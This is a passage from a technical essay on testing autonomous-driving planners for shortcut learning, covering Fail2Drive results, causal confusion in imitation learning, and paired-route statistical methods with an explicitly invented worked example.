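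Two differences may explain why braking transfers so much better than avoiding obstacles. First, a planner can brake for a deer exactly as it does for a pedestrian, while a new obstacle may require a different path. Second, CARLA's scenarios give planners many reasons to brake in training, including pedestrians, cyclists, traffic lights and slower vehicles, but only a few kinds of object to steer around. Fail2Drive does not separate these explanations. One way to do so would be to train a planner with more kinds of obstacle and check whether it then avoids kinds it has never seen.

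The planners stop for animals such as deer, so they have the brakes, control and reaction time to stop for hay bales blocking the road. They hit the bales because nothing in their training has linked a stationary obstacle with stopping.

### What else affects the gap

Each class contains only a few situations. The success rates that Zhong and colleagues list are all multiples of 20% in 14 of the 17 classes and multiples of 10% in the other three (CustomObstacles, BadParking and Animals). This implies five pairs in each of the 14 classes and ten in each of the other three, for a total of 100. In most classes, a single route can therefore change the success rate by 20 percentage points.

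Running each route with three seeds reduces the effect of chance within a route but adds no new situations. The results for partly dismantled construction sites are based on even fewer routes, because the five pairs in that class cover several different changes. Such results are useful for finding a shortcut, but they give only a rough idea of how often it causes a failure. The overall drops in success rate are more reliable, because they are based on 100 pairs and occurred in all seven planners.

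The results for single classes also show why the gap needs to be read together with the success rate. Zhong and colleagues' planner had no gap on routes with custom obstacles, but it succeeded on only 30% of those routes and 30% of their familiar counterparts.

Some planners had already trained in the test town, Town13. Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025) state in *SimLingo* that they recorded training drives there and withheld the town only from the planner's language training. Almost 40% of PlanT's training data comes from Town13. The version of TransFuser++ that Gerstenecker and colleagues offer for download is labelled "all_towns", although it may not be the one they scored. TCP and UniAD were trained on Bench2Drive's data, which also appears to include Town13, since Löwens and colleagues removed the town for their experiment.

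Leaving the test town out of a planner's training data can greatly lower its absolute score. CARLA's official validation routes are in Town13. When Gerstenecker and colleagues left that town out of the training data, the normalised driving score on these routes fell from 28.6 to 13.4 for PlanT and from 4.94 to 2.12 for TransFuser++. Part of PlanT's drop may be due to less varied training data.

The effect on the gap is harder to predict. Both routes of a pair are in the same place, so knowing the road should help on both. But if the planner has memorised a path, that path is most useful when nothing blocks it, so training in the town would raise the familiar score more than the changed one and widen the gap. A tester should find out which towns each version of a planner was trained on before comparing scores. The best check would be to retrain the planner without Town13 and repeat both halves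 of the test.

The routes may also become less useful as an unfamiliar test because they are public. Other teams' papers already report Fail2Drive results, including *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) and *Expand-and-Prune* (Schmidt, Fedurko and colleagues, 2026). Developers can follow the ban on training and still adjust a planner until it does well on these routes. Fail2Drive comes with a tool for building new scenarios from objects such as food carts, bins and plastic chairs, so testers can create pairs that no developer has seen and use the expert to check that they can be solved.

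All these results come from a simulator with simplified graphics, and Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that the results carry over to real roads. Real recordings contain a greater variety of objects and streets than CARLA does, so planners trained on them could have a smaller gap. Real scenes also vary in more ways than a simulated test can cover. To measure the gap on real images, researchers could use edited recordings like those in NeuroNCAP, placing a familiar obstacle and then an unfamiliar one of the same size at the same spot.

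## Moving stationary objects beside the vehicle, and the shortcuts this exposes

A tester can also move the object out of the lane instead of replacing it. A construction site in the ego vehicle's lane should change the plan, but if the same site is in the next lane, the planner should normally drive on.

Whether an object matters depends on how much room it leaves. Let $d$ be the distance between the middle of the planned path and the nearest edge of the object, $w$ the width of the car and $m$ a safety margin. The path has to change only if

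$$d<\frac{w}{2}+m$$

If a car is 1.9 metres wide and needs a margin of 0.5 metres on each side, an object is in the way when it is less than 1.45 metres from the middle of the car's path. A cone 1 metre from the middle is in the way, but one 3 metres from it is not. The right margin also depends on speed and on whether the object might move, so it may be sensible to slow down beside a crowd but not beside a mailbox.

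A planner can make two errors here. It can swerve or brake for an object that leaves enough room, or it can drive into one that doesn't. A planner can avoid either error by always doing the same thing, so a tester has to measure both. One way is to compare how often the planner steers around the same object in two positions:

$$D=P(\text{steers around}\mid\text{lane blocked})-P(\text{steers around}\mid\text{lane free})$$

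$D$ is close to 1 for a planner that judges free space well. It is 0 for a planner that never changes lanes and for one that changes lanes at every construction site, even if the latter never hits an obstacle.

### A second obstacle in the next lane

An object beside the path can also matter because it blocks the way around an obstacle. Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing End-To-End Autonomous Driving In Real-World Environments Using Zero-Shot LLMs*, trained a small network on a three-lane layout with a single obstacle in the middle lane, which the car could pass on either side. In the test, they also blocked one outer lane, leaving only one way past.

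| Blocked lanes | Free lanes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| middle (as in training) | left and right | 100% |
| left and middle | right | 44% |
| middle and right | left | 78% |

The two lower success rates add up to 122%, which suggests that the second obstacle had little influence on which side the network chose. Suppose it had no influence, and the network passes on the left with probability $p$ in both cases. If the network crashes whenever it takes the blocked side and gets through whenever it takes the free one, its success rate is $p$ when the left lane is free and $1-p$ when the right lane is free. The two rates then add up to 100%, whatever $p$ is. If the network always took the free lane, they would add up to 200%.

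Dong and colleagues do not state how many trials they ran or whether they used a simulator or a real vehicle. The percentages are consistent with as few as nine trials per layout, with four successes in one layout and seven in the other. If they ran that few, chance could easily explain both the difference between the mirrored layouts and the 22 points by which the two percentages together exceed 100%.

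In their main experiment, which is better documented, a radio-controlled car with a phone as its camera and computer drove along a hallway. The network had learned from 60 short drives by a person, with the hallway either empty or containing one cone. In the test, several cones and rubbish bins stood in a zigzag, so the car had to pass the first group on the right and the next on the left. The researchers report a 40% success rate over 30 repetitions, compared with 100% in the training layout.

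The toy-car experiments are useful because they show the problem in its simplest form, although driving in a hallway is very different from driving in traffic, and a network trained with only one obstacle at a time can hardly be expected to handle two. The network can score perfectly on the training layout by following a rule such as "if there is a cone ahead, pick a side", without having to find free space.

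### Moving a construction site

PlanT, the privileged planner, learned from about 500,000 simulated samples with many kinds of traffic. It receives a list of objects instead of images, so researchers can move one object without redrawing the scene, as Gerstenecker and colleagues did in their 2025 study of the planner.

In the original scene, PlanT planned to drive around a construction site in the ego vehicle's lane. When the site was moved to the opposite lane, PlanT still planned a detour, as if the site were in its own lane. It also adjusted its path for a site at the right-hand side of the road. As in the Fail2Drive runs, it ignored the warning sign in its own lane when the cones were missing, so it made both errors in variations of a single scene.

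These are individual examples from open-loop tests, and the study gives no failure rates for them.

PlanT receives each static object as a box with a position, size and orientation, so the position of the construction site was available in every variation. But PlanT had little need to use it to fit the training data, where the only static objects belonged to construction sites that the expert had to drive around. A rule that links such boxes with a lane change fits that data about as well as a rule that checks whether they block the lane.

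### Objects that a planner should ignore

Fail2Drive extends this test to closed-loop driving and to planners with cameras. Five of its 17 new scenario classes add something harmless to the route:

- a construction site to the right of the road
- a construction site in the opposite lane
- objects on or near the road that leave the lane free
- a crowd standing on the sidewalk
- a printed picture, such as a child or a red light, on an advertisement or bus stop

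On the familiar counterpart, the addition is missing. The table gives the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate.

| Planner | With harmless additions | Change from familiar routes |
|---|---|---|
| TCP | 42.8 | +3.6% |
| UniAD | 66.3 | −4.7% |
| Orion | 66.0 | −8.4% |
| HiP-AD | 82.3 | +4.1% |
| SimLingo | 86.8 | −5.9% |
| TransFuser++ | 93.7 | −2.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 82.9 | −13.7% |

The four strongest planners lost an average of 4.4%, less than in any other category. PlanT, by contrast, lost more than twice as much here as when it had to brake for things with a changed appearance (6.2%).

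Gerstenecker and colleagues also report that PlanT made a full evasive manoeuvre when a construction site stood beside the road. It did the same for a single mailbox on the centre line and risked hitting other vehicles. SimLingo slowed down and prepared to move into the lane on its left, but then usually drove on. Both planners were about 10% slower on average with the harmless additions, while the others kept their speed.

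The score captures little of this behaviour. CARLA does not penalise a needless swerve if the car hits nothing and breaks no rule, and a slightly slower drive may cost no points either. A small loss of score can therefore hide a large reaction. Because the two routes of a pair follow the same road, a tester could measure the reaction directly:

$$\Delta=\max_s\,\lvert y_{\text{with}}(s)-y_{\text{without}}(s)\rvert$$

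Here $s$ is the distance along the route and $y$ is the car's sideways position with and without the added object. Repeated runs without the object would show how much $\Delta$ varies by chance.

A high score in this category is also weak evidence that a planner judges free space, because following the lane is the right behaviour on most of these routes. TransFuser++ scored highest here but only 22.8 when unusual objects blocked its lane. Both results would fit a planner that fails to register many unfamiliar objects. To test this, one would have to place the same object first beside the lane and then in it. The published Fail2Drive results do not allow this comparison because the two categories mostly use different objects and routes.

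### How training drives create shortcuts

PlanT, TransFuser++ and SimLingo all learned from PDM-Lite, the rule-based expert. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger et al., 2024) explains that PDM-Lite knows in advance where the simulator will place the scenario, and gets past an obstacle by shifting a short stretch of its route into an adjacent lane. It does not work out a path from the free space it sees, so its recorded drives contain few examples of a path that adapts to an obstacle's shape or position.

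The expert's lane changes are also very similar to one another. Gerstenecker and colleagues tested the effect of this by moving the ego vehicle closer to a construction site. At a moderate distance, PlanT planned a suitable path. At a shorter distance, it needed to steer more sharply, but it planned a lane change about as steep as usual, which led into the obstacle. The site was familiar and in its usual place, so PlanT had evidently learned the shape of the manoeuvre rather than how to adapt it to the situation.

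PlanT sometimes scraped obstacles even from a normal starting position, usually because it returned to its lane too early. The expert it imitates passes very close to obstacles, so a small error by PlanT is enough for a collision.

The training data also contains only successful drives. The expert begins to overtake only when the oncoming lane is clear, so in the recordings a car that has turned toward the other lane always has a clear road ahead, and its angle becomes a cue that it is safe to go. To test this, the researchers rotated the ego vehicle in four scenes where oncoming traffic made overtaking unsafe. In all four, PlanT's planned speed jumped to normal driving speed once the car had turned by about 10 to 15 degrees. Training PlanT on artificially shifted and rotated positions had reduced the effect but did not remove it. A planner with this shortcut may fail to abandon an overtaking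 manoeuvre when a vehicle appears.

Successful drives also contain no examples of what to do after a crash. PlanT often kept accelerating after a collision and hit something else.

In one standard CARLA scenario, a parked car pulls out in front of the ego vehicle. PlanT learned to slow down before the car moved, apparently because the parked cars are arranged in a way that occurs only in this scenario. On an ordinary route, an observer might mistake this shortcut for good anticipation. But CARLA times the manoeuvre according to the ego vehicle's speed, so braking early delays it, and the ego vehicle can get closer to the still-parked car than the expert ever did. At distances below 6 metres, PlanT planned to drive on at 36 km/h, which led to a collision.

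The expert can also react to things that the planner cannot see. PDM-Lite originally braked for pedestrians who were still hidden behind a parked vehicle. A camera-based planner then has to associate the braking with something else in the image. Zimmerlin and colleagues changed the expert to brake later, once the pedestrian was clearly visible. Planners trained on the new drives hit about a quarter as many pedestrians, while the expert's own collision rate stayed the same. The later braking was also sharper and easier to learn, which may account for part of the improvement. The result is still strong evidence that the expert's style affects what a planner learns, because the researchers changed the training drives directly.

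The same study found that TransFuser++ depended on cones to finish a manoeuvre. After moving into the oncoming lane to pass a construction site, it correctly planned to return as long as the cones were in the camera image. Once they had left the image, it often planned to stay in the oncoming lane, even though the LiDAR still detected them. The construction site was an ordinary one, of the kind in its training data.

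A planner can score well on a benchmark despite such shortcuts. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the map of the surrounding road from PlanT's input but kept the route, its driving score on Bench2Drive was 93.3, compared with 92.4 with the map. The difference is within the variation between training runs. Gerstenecker and colleagues suggest that many of the scenarios can be solved without awareness of the surroundings.

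### Earlier shortcuts in imitation learning

Researchers knew about this problem well before current planners were built. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate it with a camera image that includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network can imitate the braking almost perfectly from the light alone. When the network drives by itself, the light comes on only after the network has braked, so the light can't prompt it to start braking for a pedestrian.

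In statistical terms, imitation learning estimates $p(A\mid X)$, the probability of an action $A$ given an observation $X$. Reliable driving requires $p(A\mid \mathrm{do}(X))$, the probability that the expert would take the action if someone set $X$ by hand. The two can differ greatly:

$$p(\text{brake}\mid\text{light on})\approx 1,\qquad p(\text{brake}\mid\mathrm{do}(\text{light on}))=p(\text{brake})$$

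Switching on the light by hand gives the driver no reason to brake. Moving a construction site into the next lane is the same kind of intervention. The cones and the blocked lane always occurred together in the recordings, and moving the site separates them.

More recordings of the same kind can't replace such an intervention. De Haan and colleagues trained networks to play the video game Pong, with and without a symbol on the screen that showed the previous action. The network with the symbol predicted the expert's actions better on new recordings but played worse. They also cite a driving experiment by Wang and others in the game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A network that received the car's past path did better on recorded data, but when it drove, it needed more than twice as many interventions as the version without it (2.94 compared with 1.30) and had almost twice as many collisions (6.49 compared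 with 3.38). The collision figures vary widely between runs, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the special case in which a network repeats its own previous action the copycat problem. AD-MLP's results on nuScenes show that this kind of copying can score well in an open-loop test.

Leaving out the misleading input does not always solve the problem. Gerstenecker and colleagues do not give PlanT the car's speed as an input, because in early trials the harm from causal confusion outweighed the benefit. PlanT seems to have inferred the speed from the speed limit instead. When they raised the limit from 50 to 100 and then 120 km/h in a scene with a crossing pedestrian, the planned stopping point moved closer to the pedestrian each time. A faster car does need more distance to stop, but the car's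 actual speed can differ from the limit.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found a related shortcut in CARLA. A car that is stopped in one frame, for example at a red light, is usually stopped in the next. Their network learned to associate low speed with staying stopped, and the car sometimes never moved again. A larger share of test drives failed this way as the training data grew. Networks trained on 10 hours of driving did better in most tests than networks trained on 100 hours, especially in dense traffic and in a new town. All the training drives came from one simulated town, so the additional hours mostly repeated the first ten.

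The same team noticed that the network reacted better to vehicles whose model and colour were common in the training data. They give no figures, but this is an early example of a bias toward familiar objects. Colour is easy to test because changing it should not affect how the network drives.

A planner can also learn a shortcut from the route it is given. CARLA planners often receive the route as target points in the middle of the lane, about 30 metres apart. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) trained one version of TransFuser with target points and another with commands such as "turn right". The version with target points completed 84% of the route on average, and the other completed 56%. When the researchers forced the car out of its lane, it steered toward the nearest target point, which usually brought it back into the lane. But if the next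 point lay behind a bend, the planner could cut the corner and drive into the opposing lane.

In one such case, TransFuser's own map of the road was quite accurate. Jaeger and colleagues suspected that a later step, which averaged the image information over the whole scene, made the map hard to use for planning. When they replaced this step with one that preserved positions, collisions with static objects such as poles fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Adding shifted and rotated camera views to the training data reduced them further, to 0.10. A network's design, as well as its training data, can therefore encourage a shortcut.

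### Auditing a planner for irrelevant cues

A tester cannot move every object in every scene. In *CADET*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) propose an automatic search for objects that affect the plan but should not. The search works on a trained planner without changing its weights.

For each object that the planner has detected, the method removes the object from the planner's internal representation and measures how much the plan changes. Dividing this change by the largest change in the same frame gives an influence $\tilde I_i$ between 0 and 1. A geometric rule then estimates the object's physical relevance $\rho_i$. Relevance is high if the object is in or moving into the car's path or if a collision is close, and near 0 if it stands well off to the side. In its basic form, the score is

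$$\mathrm{PCR}_i=\tilde I_i\,(1-\rho_i)$$

The method flags objects that score above 0.5, unless their relevance is at least 0.6. For example, a van parked beside the road with an influence of 0.9 and a relevance of 0.1 would score 0.81 and be flagged. If the same van stood in the lane and had a relevance of 0.8, it would not be flagged.

Guo and colleagues first tested the method on 400 artificial scenes, using a simple planner with two planted shortcuts. The planner braked for mailboxes in all weather and for billboards only in sunshine. The method found 89% of the planted shortcuts, and 95% of the objects it flagged were planted shortcuts. Flagging every object with a high influence found 92%, but only 34% of the flagged objects were shortcuts, because relevant vehicles also have a high influence. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the planted shortcuts were mostly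 objects off the car's path, which the geometric rule looks for.

They then audited SparseDrive on 81 frames from nuScenes. Removing a relevant object changed the plan by 4.6% on average, and removing an irrelevant one changed it by 0.5%, a ratio of about 9.5 to 1. SparseDrive therefore responded mostly to objects that could matter. Removing the most influential irrelevant object in each frame changed the plan by 4.8% on average, about as much as removing a typical relevant object. This similarity is weak evidence of a problem, because it compares the largest of many values with an average. With about 50 objects per frame, the largest value would be well above the average even if most of the differences were noise.

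The scoring has a similar weakness because it measures influence relative to the largest change in the frame. The object that causes this change always has an influence of 1, even if no object affects the plan noticeably. A tester should therefore check the absolute change before treating a flagged object as a shortcut.

"Irrelevant" also refers only to what the geometric rule treats as irrelevant. For example, a car stopped in the next lane may be waiting for a pedestrian whom the ego vehicle's cameras cannot see yet. Slowing down would be reasonable, but the rule would give the stopped car a relevance close to 0.

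The audit covers only objects that the planner has detected, which is its most important limitation for rare obstacles. It cannot find a reaction to a building or shadow, or reveal that the planner overlooked a sofa. Removing an object from the internal representation may also disturb the network in ways that an empty road would not.

Guo and colleagues also had SparseDrive plan without the flagged objects. Their measure of stability, which would be 1 if irrelevant objects had no effect, rose only from 0.887 to 0.896. The displacement error rose from 0.89 to 0.96 metres, although they describe it as unchanged. The audit used one planner, treated each frame separately and did not include closed-loop driving. It is best suited to finding suspicious objects, which a tester can then move or remove in a simulator to see whether the car drives differently.

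### Is a bias toward familiar cases the best explanation?

Missing inputs explain some of the failures. In a scenario where oncoming vehicles cut into the ego vehicle's lane on fenced rural roads, PlanT repeatedly hit the fences, which its input does not include. Its input also lacks its own speed, which may partly explain why it planned to drive at 36 km/h near the parked car. Pedestrians are included only while they are moving. If this rule still applied in Fail2Drive, PlanT could not have reacted to the crowd on the sidewalk, and pedestrians who paused in front of it would have disappeared from its input.

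PlanT had the position of the construction site in the opposite lane, so missing inputs do not explain why it swerved. They do not explain its reaction to the mailbox either, since PlanT must have received the mailbox as an input to react to it. Missing inputs might explain what happened in Dong's hallway, where the network used only about the middle 60% of the camera image's width, so objects at the side could drop out of view as the car approached.

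Controller error is a weaker explanation. In the open-loop tests, PlanT's plan was wrong before any controller had acted on it. PlanT also uses the same controller as the expert, and the expert does not scrape obstacles. The hallway experiment supports this too. When a large language model that can interpret images told the network whether to go left, right or straight on, the success rate rose from 40% to as much as 83%. The network and the car could evidently carry out most of the necessary manoeuvres, so choosing the direction must have been a large part of the problem.

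SimLingo's slowing could be ordinary caution, since many people slow down near roadworks and a 10% reduction in speed may be sensible. But SimLingo also prepared to change lanes, which suggests more than caution. Caution cannot explain PlanT's behaviour, because PlanT swerved toward other traffic to avoid a harmless object and ignored a warning sign in its own lane. Chance in training can also produce what looks like caution. Codevilla and colleagues trained two networks that differed only in their random starting conditions. One had more collisions with other vehicles, and the other often stopped when there was no danger.

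Replacing the cones with other objects of the same size, and varying how far the objects stand from the lane, could show whether a planner slows down out of caution or because of a shortcut. A cautious planner should slow down for any object of that size in the same place, and less so as the object moves farther from the lane. A planner that has learned to treat cones as a signal should slow down mainly for cones, and by about the same amount wherever they stand. Human drivers on the same simulated routes would provide a standard for how much caution is normal.

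A bias toward familiar cases therefore explains the central findings better than any of these alternatives, but a more precise explanation is that planners rely on cues that always accompanied the real reason for an action in the training drives. Planners also fail in situations they have seen. Many of PlanT's failures on Bench2Drive occur in obstacle scenarios that were part of its training, and TransFuser++ stayed in the wrong lane at an ordinary construction site. Reliance on such cues explains why planners swerve for cones when they don't need to, and why they fail to swerve when they need to but there are no cones. Testers can look for these cues among things that always occur together in the training data, such as a cone and a blocked lane, or a turned car and a clear road.

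## Reading the test results: a worked assessment

A single failed test rarely proves that a planner has memorised its training drives, because most failures have other possible causes. A tester has to combine several results to rule those causes out. The following example uses an invented planner, Planner X, and invented results.

Planner X uses cameras and was trained by imitation learning, one version on recordings from real roads and another in the CARLA simulator. Its developers claim that it can handle obstacles it has never seen. Before running any test, the tester writes down what results to expect if the planner has only memorised its training situations, and what to expect if it can generalise to new ones.

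| Test | If the planner has memorised | If the planner understands | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train and test on separate streets | Score drops at places that training drives had passed | Score hardly changes | A drop can come from less varied training data or a different mix of cities |
| Remove the camera images | Small drop if it copies the car's motion, large drop if it recognises places | Large drop | Blank images may confuse the network; easy scenes can keep the drop small |
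| Put a stationary vehicle in the lane | Hits the vehicle, even after detecting it | Stops or steers around it | A collision can come from a missed detection, rendering flaws or the controller |
| Replace a familiar obstacle with an unfamiliar one | Succeeds only with the familiar obstacle | Does equally well with both | The changed route may be harder or impossible |
| Move the obstacle beside the lane | Swerves or brakes as if it blocked the lane | Drives on | Slowing may be sensible caution; driving on may mean that the planner overlooked the object |
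| Move the obstacle sideways in steps | Reacts only near positions used in training, or differently for each object | Reacts once too little room is left | Random variation can hide where the reaction begins |
| Change something irrelevant, such as an object's colour | Plan changes | Plan stays the same | A planner that ignores the object also keeps its plan |

Removing the camera images can only show whether the planner uses them at all. It cannot separate memorisation from understanding, because a planner that has memorised streets also needs the images to recognise them. Replacing an obstacle and moving it out of the lane are most useful together, because a planner that always swerves, or never does, can pass one of the two tests.

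On recorded scenes, Planner X scores 3 points lower after training on separate streets, and a planner without sensors scores 1.5 points lower. Planner X loses 35 points when its camera images are blank. It therefore uses its cameras and depends only slightly on familiar streets, but neither result shows how it responds to obstacles.

Planner X collides in 30% of runs when the tester places a stationary vehicle in its lane. With a simple braking rule that uses Planner X's own detections, the car collides in only 8%, so the information needed to stop was usually available, as it was for the planners in NeuroNCAP. The tester still can't tell whether unfamiliarity caused the collisions, because the test didn't include a familiar obstacle in the same place for comparison.

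### One hundred pairs of routes

The tester therefore runs Planner X on 100 pairs of routes in CARLA. Each pair has a familiar obstacle on one route and an unfamiliar obstacle in the same place on the other.

| | Passed changed route | Failed changed route | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed familiar route | 56 | 24 | 80 |
| Failed familiar route | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The success rate falls from 80% to 60%. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, shows whether chance could explain the fall. It ignores the 72 pairs in which Planner X passed both routes or failed both, because they do not show which version is harder. If the change of obstacle made no difference, each of the other 28 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 4 is then

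$$p=2\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{28}{k}\left(\frac12\right)^{28}=2\times\frac{24{,}158}{268{,}435{,}456}\approx 0.0002$$

The factor of 2 covers an equally uneven split in the other direction. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven in about 2 of 10,000 tests, so the result is strong evidence that the changed routes are harder for Planner X. It does not show why they are harder, and 0.0002 is not the probability that Planner X understands obstacles.

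The size of the fall matters as much as the p-value. An approximate 95% interval is

$$0.20\pm1.96\times\frac{\sqrt{24+4-(24-4)^2/100}}{100}\approx 0.20\pm0.10$$

or 10 to 30 percentage points. If the tester ignored the pairing and treated the two sets of routes as unrelated, the interval would be wider, from about 8 to 32 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of testing language models, recommends paired comparisons for this reason. Some questions are hard for every model, just as some roads are hard whatever stands on them, and comparing results within pairs removes much of that variation.

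### Why five pairs are too few

Suppose that hay bales block the lane in five of the pairs, and that Planner X passes all five familiar routes and fails all five changed ones. Its success rate in this scenario class falls from 100% to zero, yet the exact test gives

$$p=2\times\left(\frac12\right)^5\approx 0.06$$

which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. With four losses and one tie, $p$ is 0.125.

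Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions of McNemar's test under 9,595 sets of conditions. They advised against ever using the exact version, because it misses too many real differences, and recommended the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value. For all 100 pairs this makes no practical difference (0.0001 instead of 0.0002), but for the five hay-bale pairs it gives 0.03 instead of 0.06. Whether the hay-bale result counts as significant therefore depends on the version of the test, so the tester should choose one in advance.

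Even with the mid-p version, five pairs are too few to estimate Planner X's failure rate precisely. Five failures in five attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 48% to 100%.

A tester who examines 17 classes is more likely to find a striking result by chance in at least one of them than a single p-value suggests. The Holm correction allows for this by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of classes, which is about 0.003 here. Ten losses in ten pairs can reach this threshold, but five pairs are too few to reach it with either version of the test.

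If the hay bales matter to the assessment, the tester should build more pairs with hay bales. Fagerland and colleagues found that, on average over a range of conditions, the mid-p test needed 24 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 35 points, 43 pairs for 25 points and about 104 pairs for 15 points. They warn that the numbers depend heavily on the conditions, so a tester should not use these averages to plan a particular study.

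### Repeated runs and related scenes

CARLA can produce different results from identical settings. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, ran the same situation five times with the same random seed and got two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs were identical until a collision, after which the physics simulation diverged. Repeating each route is therefore worthwhile, but it doesn't increase the number of different routes tested.

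Miller's analysis shows how much repetition can help. If a tester runs $n$ routes $K$ times each, the variance of the average success rate is

$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{routes}}+\frac{V_{\text{runs}}}{K}\right)$$

where $V_{\text{routes}}$ measures how much the planner's chance of success differs between routes and $V_{\text{runs}}$ measures the variation between runs on the same route. Repetition reduces only the second part. In an example where the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1, Miller calculates that four runs per item halve the variance compared with one run, but that no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

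If the tester ran Planner X three times on every route and counted the results as 300 separate pairs, the interval would appear to shrink from 10–30 points to about 14–26. The narrower interval would be wrong because the test would still contain only 100 pairs. The tester should average the three runs on each route, then compare the averages within pairs. McNemar's test needs a single pass or fail for each route, such as the majority result of the three runs, and the tester should choose that rule before the test.

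Scenes from one recorded drive raise the same problem. A car that waits behind a parked van for ten seconds produces 20 scenes at two frames per second, and a planner will probably get most of them right or most of them wrong. If all scenes from each drive had the same outcome, 1,000 scenes from 50 drives would provide only as much information as 50 independent scenes. In a reading test with several questions about each text, Miller found that the uncertainty was about three times as large when he accounted for the questions being grouped by text.

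One remedy is to resample whole drives, drawing them at random from the original set with repeats allowed, and recalculate the difference in score each time. The spread of those differences gives the interval. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) does this with groups of related scenes on the harder test set of NAVSIM's second version. On the ordinary test set it resamples single frames, which may make the intervals too narrow if neighbouring frames tend to have the same outcome.

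A claim about a training method also needs evidence from several trained networks. In *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026), each trained network drove 60 test episodes in every new town, on routes drawn from a pool of six. Its confidence intervals treat each training run, not each episode, as one observation. With only three training runs, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the mean instead of the usual 1.96. The p-value for Planner X applies only to the one network tested.

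### Stating how the plan should change

Comparing a pair of routes is a form of metamorphic testing, a software engineering method for cases where nobody can specify the correct output. As *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) explains, the tester checks whether the outputs for related inputs are consistent. For example, there is no single correct path around a parked van, but it is often clear how a change to the van should affect the path.

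Some changes should have no effect. If $s$ is a scene with a white van and $s'$ is the same scene with a red one, the planned positions $\pi(s)_t$ and $\pi(s')_t$ should be nearly the same:

$$\max_t\,\lVert \pi(s')_t-\pi(s)_t\rVert\le\varepsilon$$

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ comes from repeated runs of the unchanged scene. Other changes should have an effect in a known direction. Moving the van further into the lane should not make the car pass it faster, and removing the van should end the detour.

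A tester needs both kinds of rule, because a planner that ignores vans will satisfy every rule of the first kind.

The rules can also be wrong. A change that the tester considers irrelevant may matter. For example, painting a van as an ambulance may give the car a reason to make room. *AutoMT* (2025), which automates the method with language models, derives its rules from traffic regulations and had three experts rate how well the rules matched the regulations. It also checks whether each edited image shows the intended change, because otherwise a planner could appear to ignore an obstacle that was never added.

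### Moving an object in steps

Moving an object in small steps shows where a planner's reaction changes, while testing only two positions, one in the lane and one beside it, shows just whether it changes. With the car width and safety margin from the earlier example, a planner that judges free space should start to react when an object is about 1.45 metres from the middle of the car's path, whether the object is a cone or a bin.

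Planner X's reaction, by contrast, evidently depends on the object it encounters. When the tester moves cones toward its path in steps of 0.25 metres, it begins to steer around them at 2.75 metres, where the car still has plenty of room to pass. With bins of the same size, it begins to steer only at 0.75 metres, where the car would hit them if it stayed on its path. A larger safety margin could explain why it reacts to cones so early, but not why it reacts to bins so much later.

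Bulat and colleagues applied this idea to real planners. In one series, they narrowed the gap between two parked cars from 3.64 metres to zero in 12 steps. The ego vehicle was 1.84 metres wide, and they classed gaps below 2.30 metres as blocked. At each width, they measured how often a planner tried to drive through and how often it got through without contact.

TFv6, a recent planner that uses a camera, LiDAR and radar, usually tried to pass when the gap was wider than about 2.82 metres and usually succeeded above 2.84 metres. It therefore rarely attempted a gap it could not get through, but it also did not try in 8 of 24 runs where the car would have fitted. SimLingo and another planner, BridgeDrive, tried to drive through at every width, even when the two parked cars blocked the road completely.

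The driving score can reward this. On the blocked widths, SimLingo averaged 52.2, while the planners that always stopped averaged between 37.8 and 40.6, because driving on through a collision earns more route completion than the penalty takes away. Bulat and colleagues propose another measure, called decision accuracy:

$$\mathrm{DA}=\tfrac12\Big(P(\text{passes without contact}\mid\text{passable})+P(\text{stops}\mid\text{blocked})\Big)$$

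A planner that always stops has a decision accuracy of 0.5, and one that always drives on has at most 0.5. Over this series and two others with oncoming traffic, BridgeDrive's average driving score was 71.8, close to TFv6's 75.5, but its decision accuracy was 0.26, compared with 0.60 for TFv6.

The planners' success depended on more than clearance. SimLingo passed cleanly through gaps as narrow as 2.44 metres between street barriers and a vending machine, but it needed 3.38 metres between the parked cars. HiP-AD needed more room between the barriers and the machine (2.85 metres) than between the cars (2.51 metres). The layouts differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

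TFv6 gave a clearer result in a test where a vending machine and two waste bins beside an open road were placed closer to the lane, and then further into it, at each step. It did not pass them in 20 of 36 runs, including some where nothing reached into the lane, and only at the deepest step did it pass in every run. If caution about clearance explained this, TFv6 would have passed less often as the objects reached further into the lane. Bulat and colleagues suggest that it reacted to the cluttered scene rather than to how far the objects reached into the lane.

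These curves are based on only three runs per step, so the exact widths are uncertain. Each series also uses one basic scene, and a planner might behave differently on another road.

### Combining changes

A planner may handle an unfamiliar object and an unusual position separately but fail when they occur together. To find out, a tester needs four versions of a route: one with neither change, one with each change alone and one with both. If $S_0$, $S_A$, $S_B$ and $S_{AB}$ are the success rates, the interaction is

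$$I=S_{AB}-S_A-S_B+S_0$$

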